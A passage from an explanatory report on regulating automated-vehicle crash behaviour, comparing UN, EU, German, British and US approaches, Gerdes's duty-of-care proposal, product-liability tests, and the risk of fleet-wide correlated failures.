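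Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. American safety standards must set specific, objective requirements, while the UN rules rely mainly on a "safety case", a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is free from unreasonable risk. NHTSA is taking smaller steps. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that in June the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for reporting on automated vehicles, and in July it listed plans to consult on how to assess their performance. Neither step specifies what a car should do when it can't save everyone.

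### Gerdes and the duties of drivers

Chris Gerdes, the Stanford engineer who wants a car to resolve a conflict with whoever created it, thinks the law already contains an answer. He and Ford studied the traffic code, court decisions and jury instructions to find out when an automated car may break traffic law. They concluded that every driver owes other road users a duty of care, and may break a traffic rule only when that is necessary to avoid a collision. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that a car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way. If another car is coming, the automated car must stay in its lane and do everything it can to avoid the cyclist there.

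This verdict doesn't depend on the number of lives. If five cyclists swerved in front of Gerdes's car and the oncoming car had one occupant, his car would still brake in its lane. He argues that nobody can reliably predict in an instant what injuries a collision will cause. He also thinks drivers who obey the law are entitled to expect that no car will be deliberately steered into them.

His proposal is less helpful when nobody is at fault, such as when a tree falls on the road or a sinkhole opens, which are both examples Gerdes mentions. If a tree falls and the car must hit one of two groups of lawful drivers, there is no one to resolve the conflict with. The same problem arises if two groups of pedestrians both step out illegally. A designer could use the number of people as a tiebreaker in these cases and still follow Gerdes's principle everywhere else.

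Gerdes's view of fault can also conflict with the German commission's rule. Suppose a child runs into the road, and the car can avoid her only by hitting a wall and killing its passenger. On Gerdes's view, the child created the conflict and the passenger is innocent. The commission's rule would instead favor the child if riding in a car counts as taking part in the risks of traffic and the child doesn't count as involved. But the commission also says nobody may oblige a passenger to die for others, so its answer is unclear.

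### Product liability in the United States

American courts may have to judge a car's algorithm after a fatal crash. Most states apply a risk-utility test, which compares a design's dangers with its benefits and usually asks whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative. Suppose an extra sensor costs $300 per car and would prevent one death for every 20,000 cars. At the federal value of $13.7 million per life, the sensor is worth $685 per car, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. A jury doesn't have to use that value, however.

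Murphy and Rubenstein (2016), both product-liability lawyers, point out in *Why Autonomous Cars Aren’t Hit by the Trolley Problem* that the test doesn't distinguish between a car's occupants and the public. They think a manufacturer is less likely to be liable if its cars give both equal weight. But Gerdes expects significant liability for a company whose car kills one person to save five. Both views could be right, because a car can give everyone equal weight in ordinary driving without ever steering into a bystander.

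The test can also take account of harm beyond the crash that led to the lawsuit. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, states that an alternative design isn't good enough if it would have prevented the plaintiff's injury but created equal or greater dangers elsewhere. Suppose a car brakes and kills five people, and their families argue that it should have swerved and hit one person instead. If a swerving design would save 44 lives a year but kill 60 people through false alarms, the manufacturer has a strong defence. The swerving design would be harder to defend in court, where the jury would hear from the family of the one person it killed.

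### Failures the rules guard against

The table compares how these texts deal with three ways a crash rule can backfire.

| Text or proposal | Lost public acceptance | Exploitation | Harm outside the car's own collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| German commission | No choice by age or sex, and no duty on passengers to die for others | Protection against hacking | Recognised for property damage, but left out of the rule |
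| 2020 European report | A fair share of risk for each kind of road user | Little protection | Mostly limited to road risk |
| EU regulation | No ranking of outsiders below passengers | Protection against hacking | Safe responses to emergency vehicles, and care not to disrupt traffic |
| British draft principles | No group left with a disproportionate increase in risk | Mostly left to other rules | Safe interaction with emergency services |
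| Gerdes's proposal | No danger to people who obey the rules | A fake crowd can't make the car hit a bystander | None |
| US product liability | Compensation for people whom a defective design hurts | Possible claims over foreseeable misuse | Possible claims, but hard to prove |

Even if a car is protected against hacking, a pedestrian who knows it will brake could step out in front of it. One response to an earlier British consultation warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around overcautious cars. The EU's requirement to consider vulnerability could encourage a designer to program a car to hit a cyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, because a helmet isn't clearly a personal characteristic.

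The EU regulation's definitions of risk also leave out people who are waiting for an ambulance. The regulation calls a risk unreasonable if the overall danger to vehicle occupants and other road users is higher than with a human driver in comparable conditions. Its definition of a minimal risk condition, like SAE International's, covers only the risk of a crash.

### One car and a whole fleet

Most of these rules for driving behaviour apply to one vehicle at a time, but some failures appear only when many vehicles do the same thing. Suppose two fleets each have 3,000 cars, and each car has an average chance of 1 in 10,000 of getting stuck on a given day. In the first fleet, the failures are unrelated, so a single car gets stuck about every three days. In the second, no car gets stuck for 999 days, and then a power cut strands 300 at once. Both fleets have the same failure rate per car, so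 a limit on that rate would treat them the same, although the second could block much of a city.

The new rules partly cover fleets. The UN texts require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use, and Britain's transport secretary must publish a yearly report on how self-driving vehicles perform overall. Both could reveal a pattern that no single crash would show, but only after it has appeared on the road. The EU has capped some fully automated models at 1,500 registrations a year. Europalov quotes the European Commission's view that it can now start lifting that cap, beginning with cars that park themselves. The cap limits how many cars can fail together, but 1,500 cars could still cause trouble if most were in one city.

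California's exclusion zones and Texas's emergency plans address the problem more directly because they apply to what a company does with all its cars during an emergency. A national regulator could also test a company's whole fleet before it grows. The regulator could simulate a power cut, count how many cars would stop where they block a street, and require enough remote staff to clear them within a few minutes. A company that wanted to double its fleet would have to pass the test again with twice as many cars.
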